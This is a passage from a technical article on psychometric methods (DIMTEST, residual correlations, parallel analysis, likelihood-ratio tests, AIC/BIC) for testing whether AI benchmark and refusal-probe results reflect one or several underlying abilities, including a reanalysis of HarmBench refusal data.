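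In the invented battery, AT1 would be the 12 agent probes (23% of the 52), AT2 would be 12 original probes of similar difficulty, and PT would be the other 28. Within each group k, the analyst compares the ordinary estimated variance of AT1 scores, σ̂²ₖ, with σ̂²_U,k, the estimated variance if the items were independent. The second is the sum of p(1 − p) over the items, where p is the item's pass rate in that group. (Nandakumar and Stout use average scores, which divides both variances by M².) For 12 agent probes with 50% pass rates, the independent variance of the number of passes is 12 × 0.25 = 3. If each pair of probes has a correlation of 0.16 within the group, the real variance is about 8.3, because positive covariance makes very high and very low counts more common.

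The analyst divides the difference by its standard error Sₖ and combines the K groups:

T_L = (1/√K) Σ (σ̂²ₖ − σ̂²_U,k)/Sₖ

Examinees with similar PT scores still differ somewhat on the trait, so the AT1 items covary a little even on a one-dimensional test. This is the positive bias of the leave-pair-out Q3 in another form. AT2 corrects for it. Its items have the same difficulties and undergo the same imperfect matching, but should have no extra trait in common. The analyst computes the same quantity for AT2, calls it T_B, and forms

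T = (T_L − T_B)/√2

For a long one-dimensional test with many examinees, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so we reject the hypothesis of one dimension at the 5% level when T is above 1.645.

DIMTEST's weak point is the choice of AT1. *A DIMTEST diminuendo*, a critique that calls the method "severely flawed", begins with the division into subtests. Nandakumar and Stout had already found a problem with that division. In data simulated from a one-dimensional model of a science test, the original procedure rejected unidimensionality in 13 of 100 trials instead of the intended five. Factor analysis had tended to put the easiest items in AT1. The next easiest went into AT2, which left mostly hard items in PT, and hard items distinguish poorly among weak examinees when guessing is possible. Nandakumar and Stout revised the procedure to address this. Evaluators who extend a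 battery don't need factor analysis, because the added probes are AT1, but they can still run into the same problem if those probes are all very easy or very hard.

DIMTEST also needs many rows. Hattie and colleagues cite simulations in which it did best with more than 25 items and more than 500 examinees. Nandakumar and Stout recommend dropping any group smaller than 20, so 60 models give at most three groups. Even if PT measured the trait perfectly, about a fifth of the trait's variance would remain within those three groups. In the continuous example, this remaining variance alone gives each pair of added probes a covariance of 0.07, compared with 0.16 from the new dimension. AT2 removes this excess covariance on average but adds noise. With 60 models, it is better to use residuals from a fixed original-scale trait and a simulated null. DIMTEST suits leaderboards with thousands of entries.

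In their simulations, Hattie and colleagues found that DIMTEST's results differed depending on whether the traits combined as a weighted sum or in the partially compensatory form. Power figures from weighted-sum simulations may therefore not apply to agent probes, which may fit the partially compensatory form better.

### Modification indices

Software for factor models often reports a modification index for each pair of columns. A one-factor model fixes the residual covariance of every pair at zero. The index estimates, without refitting the model, how much its chi-squared misfit would fall if the analyst let one of those covariances vary. It is a score test, also called a Lagrange multiplier test. The index equals s² divided by the variance of s, where s is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the omitted covariance, measured at zero. If the covariance really is zero, s should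 be small, and the index follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

In *A comparison of item-fit statistics for the three-parameter logistic model*, Glas and Suarez Falcon studied a version of this test for item response models that can be used, among other things, to check for violations of local independence. Christensen and colleagues consider statistics of this kind a better option than simulating cutoffs for Q3, because their chance distributions are known.

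For one pair with a known trait, the index is about n times the squared residual correlation, where n is the number of models. With 60 models and a correlation of 0.25, the index is 60 × 0.0625 = 3.75, just below the threshold of 3.84. If a refit lowers the correlation to 0.16, the index falls to 1.5. The full battery has 1,326 pairs, and about 66 of them would pass the threshold by chance. Correcting for multiple tests across only the 66 agent pairs raises the threshold to about 11.3, which a typical pair would need 180 models to reach.

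An analyst who repeatedly frees the largest covariance and refits can end up with a one-factor model that fits well but has many freed covariances. If most of these are between pairs of added probes, they together represent a second dimension. The analyst can test for this by giving all 66 pairs one common residual covariance and calculating the index for that parameter. In the example, the index is about 60 × 66 × 0.0625, or 248, because the test pools the evidence from all 66 correlations, as their average does.

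### Near-duplicate probes

A high average can also come from a few nearly identical probes. Christensen and colleagues distinguish this kind of dependence between particular responses from a further dimension. Anyone who can walk several miles can walk one mile, so the answers to questions about the two distances are dependent whatever else the questionnaire measures. In the astronomy test, item 18 asked which of four spectra came from an object at rest, and item 19 asked which came from the slowest moving object. Their Q3 was 0.51, since solving the first gave a student most of what was needed to solve the second.

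Stout separates the two cases by how much of the test they affect. In *A New Item Response Theory Modeling Approach with Applications to Unidimensionality Assessment* (1989), he considers a long test in which all the items depend on one trait and items 1 and 2 also depend on another. Under strict local independence, this test is two-dimensional. Under his definition, it has one essential dimension, because the average residual covariance shrinks towards zero as the test grows. If a fixed proportion of the items share a factor, the average does not shrink to zero, and the factor counts as a dimension. The 12 agent probes are nearly a quarter of the battery, and will remain so if the evaluators keep adding both kinds of probe in the same proportion.

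Inspecting the 66 individual correlations usually distinguishes a shared dimension from a few duplicated probes. Suppose the agent probes have no second trait in common, but three pairs of them are near-copies with residual correlations of 0.7. The average correlation over the 66 pairs is then 0.03, two standard errors above zero, while the typical pair's correlation is zero. With a shared dimension, the average and the typical correlation are both near 0.25. Dropping one probe from each duplicated pair brings the average to about zero in the first case but leaves it near 0.25 in the second.

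Correlations caused by shared templates are harder to spot. Suppose the evaluators wrote the 12 probes from four email templates, three probes to a template, and only probes from the same template correlate, at 0.5. Then 12 of the 66 pairs are affected, and the average correlation across all pairs is 0.09. That is more than five standard errors from zero and could be mistaken for a weak dimension. The evaluators can avoid this mistake by averaging only the 54 pairs whose probes come from different templates. This check can't distinguish a real trait from a scaffold or scorer shared by all 12 probes, because either would also make probes from different templates correlate.

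Similar wording is a useful warning sign of residual correlation. Yazdani and colleagues sorted pairs of criteria by how much vocabulary they shared. Among the most similar pairs, 14% to 24% had residual correlations above the simulated threshold, depending on the data set, compared with 10% to 12% in simulated data. Among the least similar pairs, the share was within one percentage point of the simulated share.

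Analysts can delete one item from each near-duplicate pair or merge the pair into a single item scored 0, 1 or 2. The astronomy researchers merged three pairs to avoid losing information, but had to drop another item that remained dependent on several others. Christensen and colleagues compared both options on the hyperactivity scale and found that merging gave a better fit and more test information.

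### Q3 on ARC, HellaSwag and GSM8K

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports Q3 for five benchmarks, using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. ARC contains science questions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common falsehoods, and WinoGrande contains sentences with ambiguous pronouns. The adjusted values are Q3 minus the average Q3.

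| Benchmark | Models | Items | Mean Q3 | 99th percentile of adjusted Q3 | Pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,747 | 839 | 0.011 | 0.208 | 1.1% |
| HellaSwag | 3,467 | 5,600 | 0.004 | 0.202 | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 3,775 | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 4,635 | 627 | 0.011 | 0.257 | 2.1% |
| WinoGrande | 4,680 | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well and that the few dependent pairs probably share templates or topics. The figures rule out strong dependence between most pairs, but they are much weaker evidence against a second dimension. When the trait is estimated from the same items, each model's residuals roughly cancel, so the mean residual correlation is almost automatically near zero. It was also near zero in the example with two sets of 40 probes.

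The 1% of pairs above 0.20 is also ambiguous. If a tenth of a benchmark's items were all linked to one another, their pairs would make up about 1% of the total. ARC's 1.1% could therefore be thousands of unrelated near-duplicate pairs or a single cluster of about 88 questions. Chance is unlikely to explain either, because with 3,747 independent models an adjusted Q3 of 0.20 is about 12 standard errors from zero. Plotting which items the flagged pairs share would help distinguish the two cases.

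Before fitting, Li and colleagues also removed items that more than 95% of models answered correctly and items whose correlation with the total score was below 0.1. The second rule makes sense for building an efficient test of one ability, but it would delete any group of items that measured something unrelated to that ability. The models are also old. About nine in ten of the ARC models with a known release date came out before May 2024.

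Each benchmark was analyzed separately, so the results do not show whether ARC and GSM8K measure the same trait, or what would happen if someone added agent probes to either. To find out, evaluators would have to name the added probes in advance, estimate the trait without them, and average the residual correlations among them.

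## How many dimensions benchmark results have shown

Since 2023, researchers have used principal component analysis and exploratory factor analysis to count the separate abilities behind language models' benchmark scores, and have found between one and eight. Both methods search the whole response matrix for dimensions, so evaluators don't have to name a set of probes in advance, as they do when they test residual correlations.

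### Components and factors

Both methods start from the correlations between columns. In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until there are as many components as columns. The variance of each component is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Every standardised column has a variance of 1, so with p columns the eigenvalues add up to p, and each component explains a share of the total variance equal to its eigenvalue divided by p.

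Exploratory factor analysis fits a factor model without setting any loadings to zero in advance. With uncorrelated factors, the model is

R = ΛΛ′ + Ψ

where R is the correlation matrix, Λ holds the loadings, and the diagonal matrix Ψ holds the variance that each column shares with no other. Principal component analysis has no Ψ. As Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, this amounts to assuming that all variance is shared and that no benchmark has measurement error of its own.

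Percentages of variance from factor analysis and principal component analysis are not comparable. For example, if five benchmarks each load 0.6 on a single factor, that factor accounts for 36% of their variance. But the first principal component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.44, so it accounts for 2.44 / 5, or 49%.

The choice of method matters more when one column is unlike the rest. Suppose ten benchmarks all correlate at 0.7 and an eleventh correlates with none of them. Principal component analysis gives a first component with an eigenvalue of 7.3 and a second, with an eigenvalue of 1, that is just the eleventh benchmark. Factor analysis finds one factor and puts the eleventh benchmark's variance in Ψ. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods on the same 60 models and 44 tasks. The two solutions often disagreed beyond the strongest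 dimension, and several of the components depended on a single task. Factor analysis is the better choice for finding a dimension that several added probes share.

### Horn's parallel analysis

Columns of random numbers correlate a little by chance, so some eigenvalues will exceed 1 even when there is nothing to find. In 1965 John Horn proposed comparing the real eigenvalues with those of random tables of the same size:

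1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Generate many random tables with the same numbers of rows and columns. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses 500 tables of normally distributed numbers. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, instead shuffled each column of the real table separately, 10,000 times. Shuffling keeps each benchmark's spread of scores but breaks the links between benchmarks.
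3. Find the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues at each rank.
4. Keep dimensions, starting with the largest, until a real eigenvalue falls below its random counterpart.

The factor version first replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with estimates of the variance each column shares with the others. The two versions can give different counts. On a matrix of eight ability estimates, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept two dimensions with the component version and three with the factor version. They say the component version tends to keep too few.

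An older rule, named after Henry Kaiser, keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1. It keeps far too many dimensions when the table is small. A random table of 60 rows and 44 columns has about 18 eigenvalues above 1.

### How a large first component hides a second

The eigenvalues have a fixed total, so a large first one leaves little for the rest. Krakauer analysed 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks and found a first eigenvalue of 4.50, or 90% of the variance. The other four eigenvalues totalled about 0.5, so the second could not have reached the 1.48 required to pass parallel analysis, however the remaining variance was distributed.

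This problem arises because the random tables have no general factor, so they leave far more variance for the second eigenvalue than the real table does. A fairer comparison uses null tables simulated from a one-dimensional model.

The invented battery shows how much this matters. Treat its 52 probes as continuous scores, and let all of them load 0.6 on the old trait and the 12 added probes also load 0.4 on a new one. With 60 independent models, the approximate figures are:

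| Eigenvalue tested | Compared with | Typical value | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, all 52 probes | Unrelated random columns | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Second, all 52 probes | Data simulated from one dimension | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| First, residuals of the 12 added probes | Data simulated from one dimension | 4 | 2.3 |

Standard parallel analysis would almost always miss this second dimension, even though nearly a quarter of the battery depends on it. Changing the null would reveal it more often than not. The method in the last row estimates the trait from the original 40 probes and analyses only what that trait leaves unexplained in the added ones. This would reveal the dimension nearly every time. So when a study reports that parallel analysis kept one factor, a second factor of this size may still be present.

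### The main studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. Using the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, they identified three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors explained 82% of the variance, but the fit was poor, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 where 0.90 is the usual minimum. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, which suggests that the two factors reflect a real difference in training. However, most of the tasks behind the language-modelling factor also share a metric, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

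David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) specified the abilities in advance. Kearns recounts that they reduced 3,862 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard to 591, largely to remove redundant ones, then tried and failed to fit separate abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. Their study is often cited for its general factor, which had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance, but the statistical model that fit also included a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

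In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks. The first three components explained about 97% of the variance, and the first alone nearly 80%. The third mainly reflected programming, but only one of the eight benchmarks tested programming, so this component may mostly reflect variance specific to that benchmark.

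Two more recent studies used scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and both found a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot with twelve benchmarks, four of them meant to represent paid work or agent tasks. Only 96 model configurations had all twelve scores. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and parallel analysis again kept one factor. Because the two studies share a leaderboard, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

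Zhu also ran a prediction test, and the results suggest that one factor does not fully describe the scores. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time, fitted factors to the other eleven, and used them to predict the hidden scores. For the four economic benchmarks, three factors gave a mean squared error 0.037 lower than one factor did (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. The gain is small, and it reversed when Zhu used tree-based predictors, which were less accurate overall. But under the linear methods, three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better than one did, even though no retention rule had selected three. In this battery, the first component explained 79.4% of the variance, so a second would have needed to explain more than half of the rest to pass parallel analysis.

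Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variance, and the benchmarks that dominated it had positive weights. The second component was borderline significant under parallel analysis. It had positive weights on agent tasks and negative weights on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, which gave the component its name.

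Other studies kept more dimensions. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles, and kept five factors. Maimon and colleagues kept eight, with labels such as "Long-document comprehension" and "Social & ethical judgment". Krumdick and colleagues confirmed a general factor in a preliminary factor analysis, but the model they fitted adds further latent dimensions.

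| Study | Models | Tests | Method and retention rule | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Factor analysis, Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Confirmatory factor analysis | 1 general, 1 other |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | Principal components, share of variance | 3 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | 1 |
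| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | 1 |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | Principal components, parallel analysis | 1, plus 1 borderline |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | Principal components, parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Factor analysis, Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |

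### Release dates and the general factor

Newer models beat older ones on almost everything, so two benchmarks can correlate across generations of models even if they test unrelated skills. If release date is the only link, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their correlations with date. In Krakauer's data, a straight-line time trend accounted for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlations with date are the square roots of these shares, 0.69 and 0.85, so date alone would make the two benchmarks correlate at 0.58.

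How much models' release dates make two benchmarks correlate depends heavily on the range of dates. If date explains 60% of the variance in each benchmark over a three-year period, and nothing else connects them, they correlate at 0.60. Among models from a single six-month window, the variance due to date is 36 times smaller, and the correlation falls to 0.04.

Epoch AI gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These last two figures need some caution, because Epoch's description of its method swaps them and counts 15 benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common, and a correlation of 0.73 from five models has a 95% interval of about −0.4 to 0.98. Epoch warns that the range of model release dates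 affects these correlations. Its data for METR's time-horizon test run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, while Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024.

Analysts can remove the time trend by regressing each benchmark on release date and analysing the residuals. In Krakauer's five-benchmark battery, this lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that release date explained half the variance of the leading factor, and that adjusting for it cut the factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points. Kearns adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A sizeable general factor remained in all three studies. As Zhu notes, adjusting for release date also removes real progress, since later models have better data and training.

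Krakauer also compared two periods. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer interprets this drop as a sign that developers had begun to specialise. That may be right, but each period has very few models, and the second is about half as long, which by itself would weaken a general factor. Krakauer also takes the negative correlations that remain after removing the first component as evidence of trade-offs between skills. These correlations average −0.24, but with five benchmarks and nearly equal weights, the average would be about −0.25 whether or not skills trade off, for the same reason that Q3 is slightly negative.

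If evaluators run an added benchmark only on recent models, the narrower range of release dates can make it appear to measure a new dimension when it doesn't. It will correlate less with the old benchmarks than the old benchmarks correlate with one another across all models. The fair comparison is with the old benchmarks' correlations with one another among the same recent models.

### Why the counts differ

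Factor analysis can find a dimension only if several tests in the battery depend on it. Burnell and colleagues included several text-prediction tests and found a language-modelling factor. The leaderboard batteries that showed only one factor had no such group of tests.

Studies with more models can detect weaker dimensions. The correlation matrix of a random table with 4,395 rows and 19 columns has eigenvalues between about 0.87 and 1.14, so Kearns could detect much weaker dimensions than a study of 60 models. But many models on that leaderboard are variants of a few base models. Random tables with 4,395 independent rows therefore set the threshold too low, and some of the five factors may reflect families of models.

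Maimon and colleagues chose eight factors without using parallel analysis. To support their choice, they removed 30% of the models at random and refitted the factors, and each factor stayed within 14 degrees of its original direction. This evidence is weaker than it seems because all the remaining models were also in the original sample, so a chance pattern would partly survive too. Fitting the factors separately to two halves of the sample would be a stricter test.

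Rotation changes how large the general factor looks without changing the fit. If every test in two equal-sized groups loads 0.7 on a general factor, and the groups load 0.4 and −0.4 on a second factor, the general factor has 75% of the shared variance. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one group loadings of 0.78 and 0.21, and the other group 0.21 and 0.78. The correlations are identical, but the factors now look like two skills with 50% of the shared variance each. The scale of the scores also affects how large the factors look. Kearns's largest factor had 72% of the shared variance on the raw scores. When Kearns transformed the scores to fit an S-shaped curve, the two largest factors had 41% and 37%.

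Averaging items into benchmarks also inflates the general factor's share of the variance. If all the items in two 500-item benchmarks measure one trait and correlate at 0.1, the trait explains about 10% of the variance in single items, but the two benchmark averages correlate at 0.98. Averaging also hides any dimensions within a benchmark. Analysing single items avoids both problems, although ordinary factor analysis of pass/fail results can produce spurious difficulty factors.

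Researchers also have to choose how to handle missing scores. Zhu and Krakauer dropped every model with a missing score, which left 96 of 421 configurations and 19 of 39 models. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases, which tends to reinforce patterns already in the table. A fair parallel analysis needs random tables with the same gaps, filled in the same way.

### What a general factor predicts for a new benchmark

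If the factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found extends to new tests, an added benchmark should load on it at around 0.8 or more. They adapted three neuropsychological tests for language models, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. But one part, a picture version of Raven's matrices (puzzles that ask for the missing piece of a pattern), correlated at only 0.09 with that average. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract visual puzzles. With ten models at most, the 95% interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, and the 0.87 is based on only six models. These results don't yet establish a second dimension, but they are a reason to test more models on visual puzzles.

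Smaller dimensions can improve predictions for new tasks. Ruan and colleagues used their components to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from the results of weaker models, and found that programming ability drove that performance. Krumdick and colleagues predicted scores on 112 held-out tasks more accurately with several dimensions than with one. But how well the existing dimensions predict a new test varies greatly. Kearns hid each of the 19 subtasks in turn and predicted how the top fifth of models would score on it. The mean squared error, on a transformed scale, ranged from 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins to 5.9 for questions about the timing of events.

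Epoch AI also describes two ways a general factor can arise. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. However, scores on a new benchmark for a skill that no developer had worked on would follow the general factor in the deep world but need not in the contingent one. Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world.

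Maimon and colleagues propose several checks on whether a new task is redundant. For example, they count a task as redundant if its scores correlate above 0.90 with another task's, or if adding it rotates the factors by less than 15 degrees. When they applied the checks to each of their 44 tasks, HellaSwag came out as redundant and TruthfulQA and GPQA as novel, but Maimon and colleagues report that even the novel tasks created no new dimension. A single added benchmark can hardly create one, because factor analysis builds factors only from shared variance and puts whatever one benchmark alone measures into the unique-variance term Ψ, together with its noise.

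That leftover variance can be large even after accounting for noise. Suppose a new 500-question benchmark loads 0.8 on the general factor, and models' benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The general factor explains 64% of the variance. With pass rates near one half, the standard error of a score is about 2.2 points, so noise from the limited number of questions explains only about 2%. The other 34% is stable differences between models that the general factor does not capture. These could come from another ability, or from the format, the scorer or contaminated training data.

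To find out whether such differences form a dimension, evaluators need several columns that could share it. If they average the 12 agent probes into a single score, factor analysis will assign any second trait to Ψ. Keeping the probes as 12 separate columns preserves the residual correlations that could reveal that trait.

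## Comparing models with and without the extra dimension

Residual correlations can show that the 12 agent probes share something beyond the old trait, but evaluators still have to decide how to score those probes. They can express each possible explanation as a statistical model, fit each one to the response matrix, and compare the fits.

### Three rival structures

In all three structures, a model with trait level θ₁ passes each of the 40 original refusal probes with probability σ(d + aθ₁). The structures differ only in how they model the added probes.

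| Structure | Chance of passing an added probe | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | σ(d + aθ₁) | 0 |
| Two correlated traits | σ(d + aθ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ correlate at ρ | 1 |
| Bifactor | σ(d + a₁θ₁ + a₂u), where u is unrelated to θ₁ | 12 |

If ρ = 1, θ₁ and θ₂ are the same trait, and the two-trait structure becomes the one-trait structure. For any other ρ, θ₂ is a mixture of the old trait and an unrelated part:

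θ₂ = ρθ₁ + √(1 − ρ²) u

An added probe with loading a on θ₂ therefore loads aρ on the old trait and a√(1 − ρ²) on u. This makes the two-trait structure a bifactor structure in which the ratio of the two loadings is the same for every added probe. In the continuous example from earlier sections, each added probe loads 0.6 on the old trait and 0.4 on the new one, so two traits with ρ = 0.83 reproduce the correlations exactly. The full bifactor structure fits better only if the ratio varies, for instance if responses to blatant requests depend mostly on the old trait and responses to subtle ones depend mostly on u.

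### Likelihood-ratio tests

The likelihood of a structure is the probability it gives to the observed results when its parameters take their best-fitting values. The likelihood-ratio statistic compares a larger structure with a smaller one nested inside it:

λ = 2(log L_larger − log L_smaller)

According to Wilks' theorem, if the smaller structure is correct and the sample is large, λ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are extra parameters. *A Note on Likelihood Ratio Tests for Models with Latent Variables* (Chen, Moustaki and Zhang, 2020) explains why this often fails when the extra parameters describe a latent dimension.

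The theorem requires the true parameter values to lie inside the allowed range, not at its edge. In the two-trait structure, a single trait corresponds to ρ = 1, the highest possible correlation, so the theorem doesn't apply. If there is only one trait, the best estimate of ρ is exactly 1 about half the time, and λ is then zero. The correct 5% threshold is therefore 2.71. Using the usual 3.84 halves the false alarm rate but makes a real second trait harder to detect.

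The bifactor comparison errs in the other direction, selecting the extra dimension too often. If there is only one trait, all 12 loadings on u are zero. Reversing the signs of u and all 12 loadings leaves every prediction the same, so the likelihood is symmetric around zero and its slope there is zero whatever the data. The Fisher information for these loadings is therefore zero, but Wilks' theorem requires it to be positive. Chen, Moustaki and Zhang simulated 5,000 single-factor data sets, each with six continuous scores for 5,000 subjects. A test with a nominal 5% error rate selected two factors 10.8% of the time. Pass/fail data produced a similar discrepancy.

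*Likelihood ratio tests and singularities* proves that λ still has a large-sample distribution under mild conditions, but the form of that distribution depends on the local geometry of the parameter space. Simulating the null distribution, by fitting both structures to each artificial one-trait matrix, is easier than deriving it. Every fit should start from several random points, because the software often stops short of the best fit for the larger structure, which makes λ too small and can hide a real dimension.

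### AIC and BIC

Two common criteria penalise each structure for its number of parameters, k:

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

The structure with the lowest value wins. The quantity −2 log L is the deviance, which is lower when the fit is better. In BIC, n is the number of independent observations. For a response matrix this is closer to the number of models than to the number of entries, because all the entries in a row depend on the same model's traits. The choice matters for the 60-model battery:

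| Structure | AIC penalty | BIC penalty, n = 60 | BIC penalty, n = 3,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated traits | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Bifactor | 24 | 49 | 97 |

In the continuous example, the second trait lowers the deviance by about 76 on average. The bifactor structure's 12 extra loadings also fit some noise, which lowers the deviance by another dozen or more. The bifactor structure therefore easily beats one trait under AIC or under BIC with n = 60, but could win or lose under BIC with n = 3,120. The two-trait structure wins in every case because it captures the same pattern with one extra parameter. An evaluator who tried only the bifactor structure and used the number of entries as n might wrongly conclude that one trait was enough.

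AIC's penalty rests on the same large-sample theory as Wilks' theorem, so it is only a rough guide to the number of dimensions.

### Holding out responses, models or probes

Evaluators can also hide some results, fit each structure to the rest, and predict the hidden ones. The usual measure is log-loss, the average of −log p over the hidden results, where p is the probability the structure gave to the result that occurred. Lower is better, and giving every result a probability of 0.5 scores 0.693.

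The simplest design hides single entries, such as a random 20% of the matrix. Hardy (2026) argues in *Refactor Analysis* that this makes predictions look too good, because every hidden entry shares its row and its column with visible ones. For example, if the agent probes include three pairs of near-copies, an extra dimension can improve the predictions just because one copy is usually visible when the other is hidden. Hiding single entries tests whether a structure describes these models on these probes, but not whether it would hold for other models or probes.

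To test whether the structure extends to new models, the evaluators estimate the probe parameters from, say, 48 models and predict results for the other 12. They must reveal some of the new models' results on the added probes, or the second trait can't help. Suppose the old trait is known exactly in the continuous example. The variance of the prediction error for one added probe, when n other added probes are visible, is

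0.48 + 0.16/(1 + n/3)

With n = 0 this is 0.64, the same as with no second trait. It falls to 0.53 with six visible probes and 0.52 with nine. An evaluator who reveals only the 40 original probes would see no improvement and might wrongly dismiss the second trait.

New probes raise a similar difficulty, since nobody can predict results on a probe without knowing how hard it is. Hardy's solution is to hide a block of the matrix (some models' results on some probes) and predict it from those models' results on the other probes and the other models' results on the hidden probes. Agent probes that share an email template should all be hidden together.

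### How large is the second dimension?

With enough data, model comparison will favor the larger structure even if the second dimension is trivial, so evaluators also need a measure of its size. The simplest is the latent correlation ρ, which estimates how closely the two traits would correlate if the battery measured both without error. Among AI models with the same level of the original trait, the second trait still varies with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). This is 0.56 when ρ is 0.83, and 0.26 when ρ is 0.965.

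For a bifactor structure, the usual measure is the explained common variance, the general factor's share of all the variance that probes have in common:

ECV = Σa₁² / (Σa₁² + Σa₂²)

The loadings here are for standardised scores. In the continuous example, all 52 probes load 0.6 on the old trait, which contributes 52 × 0.36 = 18.72. The new factor contributes 12 × 0.16 = 1.92 through the 12 added probes. The ECV is 18.72/20.64, or 91%, which many analysts would take as support for a single score. But the ECV depends on how many probes the evaluators added, and would be 82% with 40 added probes of the same kind. Calculated over the added probes alone, it is 0.36/0.52, or 69%, however many there are. That figure also equals ρ², because the ratio of the loadings is constant. It is the better one to report when the question is about the added probes.

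### Three kinds of refusal in HarmBench

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, compared such structures on HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour. They used results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and counted a response as a pass only if both AI judges gave it a perfect safety score. Of the 398 usable items, 199 are direct requests, 99 place the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

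They hid 20% of the responses, repeated this for five random splits, and kept the best of 20 starts for each fit. Subtracting the penalty from each AIC they report gives the deviance on the training responses:

| Structure | Fitted values | Held-out log-loss | Training deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 877 | 0.470 | 24,052 |
| One dimension, Rasch | 479 | 0.330 | 16,200 |
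| One dimension, guessing parameter | 1,275 | 0.322 | 15,050 |
| Three named factors, Rasch | 641 | 0.263 | 12,599 |
| Three named factors, two-parameter | 1,039 | 0.258 | 11,629 |
| Seven harm topics, two-parameter | 1,363 | 0.255 | 11,235 |

The three named factors are direct, contextual and copyright requests. The guessing parameter gives each item a minimum chance of being passed. HarmBench items involve no guessing, but the parameter could account for passes by weak models that "refuse" because they cannot produce the harmful text.

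The fall from 0.470 to 0.258 greatly exaggerates the evidence for extra dimensions. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the two-parameter model should fit the training data at least as well, but its deviance is almost 8,000 higher. The software maximises an approximation to the likelihood, which might explain a small reversal but hardly one this large. The one-dimensional two-parameter fit probably failed, even with 20 starts. Replacing it with the best one-dimensional alternative removes 0.148 of the 0.212 gap, or 70%.

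Stewart and colleagues treat the guessing version as the main one-dimensional alternative to the three-factor version. The remaining gap of 0.064 between them is substantial, as the three-factor version raises the typical probability given to the actual result from 72% to 77%. It also did better in all five splits and from every random start. Unequal discriminations can't explain the result, because the gap is similar (0.067) between two Rasch versions, one with a single dimension and one with the three factors.

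AIC and BIC also support several factors. The auditors' BIC counts about 25,800 training responses as independent observations rather than 81 models, but BIC favors the three-factor Rasch version over the one-factor version under either count, because the three-factor version lowers the deviance by about 3,600 with only 162 extra fitted values.

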